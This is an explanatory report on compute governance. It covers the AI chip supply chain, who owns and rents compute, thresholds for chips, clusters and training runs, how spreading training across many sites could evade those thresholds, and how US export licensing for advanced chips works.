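# Controlling access to AI chips and cloud compute: duties on suppliers compared with penalties on users

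## AI chips, rented compute, and who supplies them

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware to influence who develops artificial intelligence, and how. Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips that very few firms can make. Governments can place duties on the firms that make, sell or rent out those chips. They can also punish people who hold or use the chips without declaring them.

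The best-known measure is the US export controls on advanced AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, traces them to October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of these chips to China. An executive order of October 2023 added reporting duties inside the United States, and a second order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari finds only proposals and early negotiations at the international level.

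### The chip and the cluster

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It performs huge numbers of the same multiplications and additions at once, whereas a general-purpose processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed to render images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of the current AI era to about 2010–2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs.

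Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 16-bit numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Analysts usually add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100.

A single chip is too slow for frontier training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 running at its peak rate would take about 320 years to do that much computation. Twenty thousand would take about six days at peak rate, but longer in practice because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

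The chips also have to sit close together. A large model does not fit in the memory of a few chips, so developers spread it over hundreds or thousands, which must exchange results constantly during training. According to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, distance slows this exchange, which lengthens training and can make the model worse. By the article's rough estimate, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on laptops would take 10,000 MacBook Pros running for a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, compared with less than $1 million for the same training on data-centre chips at 2023 prices, and nobody had a working method for doing it on laptops.

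Clusters have grown because demand for compute has risen faster than chips have improved. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and rose by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so developers spent more money to buy more chips.

### Owning and renting

A developer can buy chips and house them in its own data centre, or rent computing time from a cloud provider, which lets customers run programs on its machines over the internet. Legal texts call this service infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Renting is more common. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave. Among independent developers,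 only Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX as SpaceXAI, owned most of the compute it used. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press.

### One chip, from lithography to tenant

ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to print circuits for AI chips. These machines use light of very short wavelength to mark out the finest patterns on a silicon wafer. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not appear quickly. However, Sastry and colleagues report a dissenting view that manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV if they accepted a large loss of efficiency.

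Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, use these machines to produce the logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for most advanced chips. The die needs very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Advanced packaging then joins the die and memory on a common base. The main packaging process, CoWoS, also belongs to TSMC, and Epoch AI describes its capacity as essentially under TSMC's control.

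Memory and packaging were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the other wafers went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. An official tracking AI chips would therefore encounter far fewer unrelated products at the packaging stage, where almost every unit ends up in an AI chip, than at the wafer stage.

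An AI chip carries the name of the firm that designed it. Nvidia and AMD sell their chips to outside customers. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so much of that hardware is never sold, although Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

Server builders, distributors and resellers can stand between a chip's designer and its owner. A server builder combines the chips, commonly eight to a machine, with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. It may sell directly to the eventual owner, or to a distributor that buys in bulk and supplies resellers, who deal with smaller customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that a chip vendor's immediate customer can be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Nvidia may therefore record a sale without dealing directly with the final owner. This matters less for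 its biggest customers. Epoch AI notes from Nvidia's disclosures that four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. The other half is spread across more customers, and distributors and resellers presumably play a larger role there.

The last two parties in the chain are the owner, who installs the servers, and the tenant, who rents time on them. There can also be intermediaries between them. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out to its own customers. Meta owns one of the largest server fleets in the world but also rents from Google and CoreWeave. SpaceX now rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google.

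The table gives the latest figures for each stage. The most recent come from market analysts. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers foundries, and Counterpoint Research covers memory.

| Stage | Leading firms | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, sole maker | 2024 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Foundry, advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | 2025 | Epoch AI |
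| Foundry, all chips, by revenue | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Second quarter 2026 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Second quarter 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, essentially all | Undated | Epoch AI |
| Designer, by computing capacity | Nvidia over 60%; Google and Amazon much of the rest | Undated running count | Epoch AI |
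| Server builder, distributor, reseller | No estimate | – | – |
| Owner, by computing capacity | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | Fourth quarter 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud provider | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, almost certainly the top three for AI; no shares | Early 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Tenant or user, in H100-equivalents | OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million | December 2025 | Epoch AI |

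These shares measure different things. TSMC's 72.5% covers every kind of chip that foundries make for customers, including cheap ones, so the 90% figure is the better guide to AI chips. Nvidia's share is much lower than the "over 90%" that Sastry and colleagues gave in early 2024, but they counted only data-centre GPUs, while the newer figure includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The owners' share is an estimate with incomplete coverage, and Epoch AI leaves chips smuggled into China out of its Chinese totals.

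Some market shares also change quickly. SK hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory market fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, but the number of firms stayed at three. China's CXMT reached 10% of the wider computer memory market in the same quarter but does not appear among the makers of high-bandwidth memory. Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated, with the five largest owners' share of the world total rising from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

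### Licences, registers, and the two sides of a control

A licence is permission that someone must get before a sale, transfer or use. A register is a record of which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. A government can have either without the other. With car registration, for example, the authorities know who owns each vehicle, but nobody needs their approval to buy one.

Supplier-side controls are duties on those who make, sell or rent out compute. For example, a supplier may have to get a licence for each sale, or run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify who the customer is, who owns the customer and what the customer will do with the purchase. User-side controls are duties on those who hold or use compute, such as a duty to register it, and are backed by penalties.

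Cloud providers are both users and suppliers of computing power. Microsoft, for example, runs chips it buys from Nvidia and supplies computing power to OpenAI. The 2023 US executive order on AI placed duties on both roles. It required companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, which is a duty on holders, and it required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, which is a duty on suppliers. One firm could owe both duties for the same building. Because only the provider deals with the customers who rent its chips, the chip maker often doesn't know who they are.

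Google designs its own AI chips and owns more AI compute than anyone else, a lead Epoch AI attributes to those chips. It rents out some of this compute and trains its own models on the rest. A rule that applies at the point of sale would miss most of what happens inside such a firm.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for their claim that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

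Large compute clusters are detectable because they use so much power and need a large building, a grid connection and permits. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, in servers that each hold eight chips and draw 10.2 kilowatts, needs about 25 megawatts before networking and cooling. OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A regulator can therefore find the places where frontier training could happen, even without the owner's cooperation, although an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. The regulator may still not be able to tell what the machines are doing, because most large data centres also run ordinary business software. Ansari points out that no published study gives the rate of false alarms when inspectors try to recognise AI training from power use.

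Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep others off it. Two users also cannot have the same computing time. Ideas lack both features. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed, and anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it for free. A regulator can therefore hope to withhold compute from a particular person or project. But the power to exclude belongs to whoever has the chip. This matters for the choice between regulating suppliers and users, because a firm that sells a chip outright gives up that power on delivery, while a cloud provider keeps it throughout the rental and can cut a customer off in the middle of a training run.

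Compute is *quantifiable* in a way that talent is not. Officials can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth, so a legislature can write a numerical threshold into law and expect firms to know whether they exceed it. But verification is weak. Ansari compared the European Union, the United States under the revoked order and the United Kingdom, and found that all three relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. The choice of unit also matters. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and a count based on 16-bit arithmetic could rank the same chips differently.

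The last property is *concentration of supply*. If one firm makes the lithography machines and one foundry makes most of the chips, a government has few parties to regulate, and a buyer they refuse has few alternatives. *Asterisk* reported that fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make advanced AI chips in 2023. Concentration is the least secure of the four properties because markets change. Ansari lists only the first three. He treats concentration as a narrowing window and compares it with the time engineers would need to build controls into the chips themselves: 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

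All four properties concern hardware, which is only a proxy for how dangerous an AI system is. The proxy works best for the training of large general-purpose models. It is less reliable once a model exists, because a single copy may run on a few dozen chips and a thief can take the file anywhere. Sastry and colleagues also concede that a small specialised model, in biology for instance, could be dangerous while using too little compute for any sensible rule to cover.

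### What a control is for

Governments have at least three different reasons to control compute, and a measure that serves one may do little for another.

One aim of controlling AI chips and compute is to deny them to a rival state. American export controls on chips for China serve this aim. They restrict sales by the buyer's nationality and the chips' destination, but don't limit what an American company trains with the same hardware. A second aim is to stop anyone, at home or abroad, from carrying out a dangerous training run. Rules with this aim have to apply regardless of nationality, including to the regulator's own leading firms. The most modest aim is to let a government see who could attempt such a run, which requires reports and records but no permits.

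The first two also differ in how much leakage they can tolerate. An analyst at Epoch AI estimates, as a best guess, that roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose 1% of them, or 160,000, were diverted. If a rival state got them all, it would still be far behind OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which each have more than 1.5 million, and the policy of denial might count as a success. But Epoch AI estimates that one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. At that ratio, 160,000 could run several, so a regime meant to prevent every run of that size would have failed.

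Sastry and colleagues divide the subject into three abilities a government can gain: visibility, allocation (influencing who gets to build what) and enforcement. Denying compute to a rival is an example of allocation, and halting a dangerous training run is an example of enforcement. Visibility comes first in practice, because officials cannot refuse or punish what they do not know about.

To learn who was training what, a government would need cloud providers' customer records as well as a list of chip owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute, so a list of owners would show Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon instead. Many chips are also used for other purposes. Based on the sum of Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, well under half of what was running. Much of the rest served advertising systems, search, smaller companies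 and other customers.

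## Choosing what to cover: thresholds for chips, clusters and training runs

A control on compute needs a threshold, or it would apply to every gaming computer with a graphics card. Lawmakers can base the threshold on the performance of a single chip, the total capacity that one party holds or rents, or the number of operations in a training run. Chip performance is the easiest to check because it appears on the manufacturer's data sheet. The size of a training run is a better guide to what the finished model can do, but outsiders can rarely observe it.

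### The power of one chip

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same measure and write it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so its TPP hardly changes. The formula leaves out the higher speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros.

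TPP measures a chip's peak performance and ignores its memory. The National Law Review (2026) lists the H100 and the later H200 at the same 15,832 TPP, although the H200 has more memory and can therefore hold a larger model. A limit on each chip's performance also doesn't restrict how many chips a buyer can acquire. Ansari points out that a buyer could combine many weaker chips, and that the export controls include no way to detect this.

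Regulators choose the consequences of exceeding a threshold separately from the threshold itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This gave sellers a better chance of a licence for chips whose performance had not changed.

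### The capacity one party holds or rents

A government can instead set a threshold on the combined computing power of all the chips one party holds. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,184 TPP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. They chose total capacity partly because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

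A rule that covers clusters has to define them. In the draft treaty, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. Ordinary internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so home computers on the same street would not count as a cluster under the connection test alone.

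The US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which the National Law Review converts to 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. It applies to data centres outside the United States and counts only the capacity they provide to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau, China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under US arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the count covers linked data centres as well as single ones. A French company could rent 100,000 chips in the same building without affecting the total. The threshold is therefore designed to deny compute to rival states and places no general limit on dangerous training.

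A cluster's capacity is also a poor indicator of how it is used. A cluster of 758 H100s could train a language model or run a recommender system that selects which products an online shop displays. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, deals with this by exempting commercial recommender systems.

Earlier American measures counted different things. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 advanced chips. Because the limit was annual, a customer could have built up a much larger stock over several years. The government never enforced the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists its low-volume exception among the parts removed. BIS guidance of May 2025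 used electrical power and told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts could power about 7,800 H100s, roughly ten times the new threshold, before accounting for networking and cooling.

### The size of a training run

The usual estimate of training compute, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also uses, is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

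Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which at that rate implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

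A legal definition must also specify how to count operations on numbers with fewer bits. In 16-bit equivalents, an 8-bit operation counts as half an operation, so a developer could halve its reported total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The draft treaty prevents this by using either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

A limit on training FLOP misses capability that a developer obtains in other ways. Ansari mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and fine-tuning, further training of a finished model. The 2023 US executive order partly addressed small specialised models by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, at 10²³ FLOP instead of the general 10²⁶.

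The table lists the main thresholds.

| What it measures | Threshold | Instrument | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity provided to companies from listed countries | 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s | US remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Morrison Foerster; National Law Review |
| Capacity of one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | Draft treaty | Proposal, 2025 | Scher and colleagues |
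| Training run | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | Proposal, 2025 | Scher and colleagues |
| Further training of an existing model | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty | Proposal, 2025 | Scher and colleagues |
| Training run | 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | In force | Ansari |
| Training run | 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Rahman |
| Training run | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological data | US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Rahman |
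| Capacity of one cluster | 10²⁰ operations a second | US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Rahman |
| Chips sold to one customer in a year | 26.9 million TPP | US AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | National Law Review |

The two general limits on cluster size differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The draft treaty's limit is 16 chips, while the other limit, 10²⁰ operations a second, is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate.

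The training thresholds also differ in which known models they cover. Rahman gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, and quotes Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025. The draft treaty would have banned all three. The EU's threshold covers the two OpenAI models but not DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 falls below California's threshold if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

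### How long a capped cluster needs

A cap on hardware can support a limit on training only if a cluster under the cap would take impractically long to exceed the limit. The time needed is:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP a second × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day (86,400 seconds). The results for three cluster sizes follow.

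| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 760 H100s (12 million TPP) | 9 hours | 38 days | 385 days | 10.5 years |
| 20,000 H100s | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 15 days | 146 days |

A cap of 16 H100s would help enforce the draft treaty's training ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a run that large would take about five years on 16 chips and few developers would wait that long. The cap would do almost nothing to enforce the approval requirement at 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 could exceed in about ten months, so officials would have to rely on reports and inspections. Its effect on the ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP falls in between, since 16 chips would take about six months to reach that threshold.

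These times depend on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed. They get 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴, and they call the two-year run only "somewhat impractical".

A threshold of 12 million TPP cannot support a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since 760 H100s would reach it in under six weeks. It could support one of 10²⁶. At 10²⁵ the answer depends on how fast the rest of the field is moving, because a developer who trains for too long will lose to a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods. Rahman uses a formula from Sevilla and colleagues' *The Longest Training Run* (2022) to find the longest run worth starting:

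longest run, in years = 1 ÷ (growth of chip performance per dollar + growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of spending)

Chip performance per dollar rises 1.37-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency threefold and spending on training 3.5-fold. As continuous growth rates these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, and the longest sensible run is the reciprocal of their sum, about four and a half months. In that time 760 H100s would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 needed. Rahman assumes that growth would be much slower under the draft treaty, which would extend the longest sensible run to about two years. The same chips could then perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4. A successful slowdown would make a fixed cap on hardware less effective, because it would be worthwhile for developers to train for longer on the same chips.

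The same calculation can also show what cap on cluster size a given compute limit requires. To prevent a developer from reaching 10²⁵ FLOP within two years, the cap would have to be about 400 H100s. It would be 40 for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and 4,000 for 10²⁶. These figures assume that each developer has only one cluster under the cap.

### Why a fixed number ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher et al. and Rahman both estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, but they take this figure from the same paper, Ho et al.'s *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), so their agreement adds no new evidence. Rahman also uses a factor of 1.5 a year for progress if the draft treaty restricted AI research, but this is an assumption, since no one has tried such a restriction.

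If progress is threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ after about two years. At 1.5-fold a year, that drop would take nearly six years. One H100 could do the work that takes 16 today after two and a half years at the faster rate, or almost seven at the slower. Scher and colleagues warn that if the faster trend continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. Their treaty restricts research into AI algorithms largely for this reason.

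Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of average progress, so a regulator who adjusted a threshold by a steady percentage would have fallen far behind.

Post-training, the training done after the first large run, creates a second problem. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A developer who starts from one of these models only has to supply the computation for further training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall the models. They set the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training to prevent large modifications, though smaller improvements would remain legal.

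Developers can also get better results by using more computation each time a model runs. Rahman cites earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson which found that this extra computation can substitute for extra training. A limit on training FLOP does not count it, but a limit on cluster size does restrict it, because the same chips train and run models. Scher and colleagues judged that models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much just by running. They say that once such a model existed, governments would also need controls on its use, which would be more invasive.

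All of this suggests that thresholds should fall over time, but Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, with regular reviews. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers pass a fixed threshold, including many who are well behind the leaders. The disagreement is partly about purpose, because a threshold for supervising the few most advanced developers has to rise with the frontier, while one for preventing a particular dangerous capability has to fall as that capability gets cheaper.

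Someone needs the power to change the threshold. The EU AI Act allows updates but contains no formula for them. In an emergency, the draft treaty would let the head of its technical body immediately change a threshold for 30 days.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could try to avoid a capacity threshold by spreading its hardware across many small sites. Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues, modelled this and concluded that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold while keeping each site below every proposed registration threshold. The hardware would cost an estimated $1.6 million for the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for the EU's 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for California's 10²⁶.

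Some of the models would be worse than these totals imply. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model no better than one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre, so four-fifths of the computation would in effect be wasted. At 10²⁴ FLOP, almost none would be. The objection is therefore strongest against low training limits, where evasion is cheap and works well. A purchase of several billion dollars would be hard to hide in any case.

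The evidence for large runs is limited. Rahman's efficiency estimates come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters. The largest published run of the relevant kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft treaty's limit. The model also assumes the developer has as much fresh training data as it wants and is willing to train for years, although a longer operation is easier to discover. Rahman considers the main finding robust but the figures above 10²⁶ FLOP substantially uncertain.

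The draft treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so spreading them across sites does not make the training legal. The US rule similarly counts digitally linked data centres together. Officials would have legal grounds to act but might not know that the sites existed.

Rahman recommends four countermeasures and rates two as highly effective against private groups: a chip register combined with location checks, and rewards and protection for whistleblowers. The other two, memory limits on unregistered clusters and short-notice inspections, rate as moderately effective. Against a state, none rates above moderate, and whistleblowing rates as low because insiders abroad are hard to reach. The location checks would also need features that current chips lack.

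Only the memory limit changes the threshold itself. Rahman proposes requiring registration for any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory, and the draft treaty now contains such a rule. Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ FLOP training run by about half and require about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. More sites require more staff and purchases, which create more chances for someone to notice the run.

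Rahman also rejects restricting internet speeds, because it would place an extreme burden on the public, and monitoring internet traffic, because it would be easy to defeat. The remaining measures depend on knowing where chips are and who bought them, so a capacity threshold offers little protection against scattered training unless a government also has records and investigators.

### Who a low threshold would catch

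High thresholds for training runs affect few organisations. The 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025 came from fewer developers, and Rahman cites a 2025 Epoch AI count of just over 30 models at the scale of GPT-4. The draft treaty's approval requirement at 10²² FLOP would affect much smaller organisations. A university group with 16 H100s could exceed that threshold in less than three weeks of training, although Scher and colleagues argue that hobbyists would not do so by accident.

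Hardware limits apply to people who may never train a large model. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a threshold at that level would affect laboratories and small companies but very few individuals. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the draft treaty's limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that military and intelligence data centres may also be above the limit even if they do no AI work.

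A fixed threshold becomes stricter as chips improve. Rahman describes the threshold's burden as low because research workstations with four to eight chips and single eight-chip servers fall below it. That holds for a server of H100s, but eight B200s total 288,000 TPP, so a department that bought one new server could exceed the limit of 253,184. A rack of 72 B200s has about ten times the permitted capacity, and five such racks exceed the American threshold of 12 million TPP.

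Epoch AI's figures give a rough upper limit on how many parties a threshold would affect. Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five largest owners held 71% of them, leaving about 4.6 million for everyone else. At most 290,000 other owners could have reached a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, and at most about 6,000 could have reached one of 758. The true numbers must be far lower, because some of these owners are large cloud companies with many thousands of chips. But the difference between the two limits shows how much more work a low threshold could create.

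The burden also depends on what the rules require of those above the threshold. Filling in a form once a year would be little work for a university. But under the draft treaty, a small laboratory might have to move its chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. A government that wanted only to know who holds compute could therefore justify a lower threshold than one that required permission to use it.

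Lower thresholds also make it harder for officials to find every site covered. Scher and colleagues expect that sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000. They think the search could become quite difficult below 100 chips, and the limit they propose is 16.

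## Licensing the sale of chips

The United States applies its thresholds for individual chips mainly through export licences, which BIS issues under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Export licensing is the most developed supplier-side control on compute, and most of its details concern who the buyer is.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose a server builder in Texas wants to sell 64 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, to a cloud company in Malaysia. The 512 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 8.1 million.

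The seller first has to classify the product. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090 in the EAR, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its TPP and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the strictest category whatever its density, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. A company can classify its own products or ask BIS for a ruling.

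The codes also cover chips made abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the US claims jurisdiction over it under the "foreign direct product" rule because TSMC uses American technology to make it. The National Law Review notes that such a chip remains under US control after another company builds it into a foreign-made server. The Malaysian company might therefore need US permission to send the servers on to Thailand, or even to hand them to another company in Malaysia.

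Next the seller checks the destination and the buyer. Sales to Malaysia have needed a licence since November 2026. A buyer's ownership can also trigger the requirement. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance, reported by Quartz (2026), that sellers had needed a licence since 2023 for any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if the buyer was located in a country such as Malaysia. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads this requirement broadly, so it can apply when a Chinese company is the real purchaser, or rents more than half of a data centre's computing capacity, even if a company from elsewhere takes delivery. BIS maintains that the rule always meant this, and it advised companies that had broken it to report themselves.

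A seller often cannot be certain who is behind a purchase, so the legal definition of "knowledge" matters a great deal. Under the EAR, a seller has knowledge of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer this awareness if the seller deliberately failed to look. BIS publishes lists of red flags, such as a customer with no business history or a freight company named as the final destination, and the seller must resolve any red flag before it ships. The 64 servers in this example would draw about 650 kilowatts, so a customer whose building had a 200-kilowatt supply would need to explain where the servers were going.

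The seller then applies to BIS online and describes the product, the quantity, everyone involved in the transaction and the intended use. The departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application. They normally have 30 days to make a recommendation, and if they disagree, the case goes to more senior officials. An executive order generally gives officials 90 days to resolve an application or send it to the president, although time spent waiting for information may not count.

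BIS judges the application under a review policy for that type of sale. Under a *presumption of denial*, the applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception. Under a *presumption of approval*, officials need a reason to refuse. *Case-by-case* review starts with no presumption either way. The table shows how the review policies described in the National Law Review and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) would apply to the same 64 servers.

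| Buyer of the 64 servers | Licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any company in the United States | No | – |
| French company, in France | No | – |
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| American company, in Malaysia | No, if the seller files monthly reports | – |
| Emirati company, in the United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved all the recipients in advance | Presumption of approval |
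| Chinese company, in China | Yes | Case by case, under strict conditions |
| Chinese company, in China, if the chips were B200s | Yes | Presumption of denial |

The two rows without a licence for foreign sites apply when the data centre does not rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Such rentals fall under a separate control.

A licence can carry conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to let American officials visit the site. These conditions still apply after delivery, but BIS has to rely on the buyer's cooperation and its own investigators to learn whether anyone has broken them. The seller must keep its records for five years.

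### What officials chose to measure, and whom to refuse

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced chips and on computers that contain them. Originally, a chip needed a licence for China if it reached 4,800 on the performance measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its main chips that calculated almost as fast but were legal to sell because they exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

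The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later. It dropped the data-exchange test, which put the A800 and H800 under control, and added a limit based on performance density to stop buyers from getting around the rules with larger numbers of small, efficient chips. A lower category covered some weaker chips, starting at 2,400 TPP for those of moderate density. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. The H20 had fast memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers questions. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory. In April 2025 the US government closed this gap by telling Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence.

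The 2023 revision also widened the list of destinations to about 40 countries to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through a third country. It still set no limit on how many chips a country could receive.

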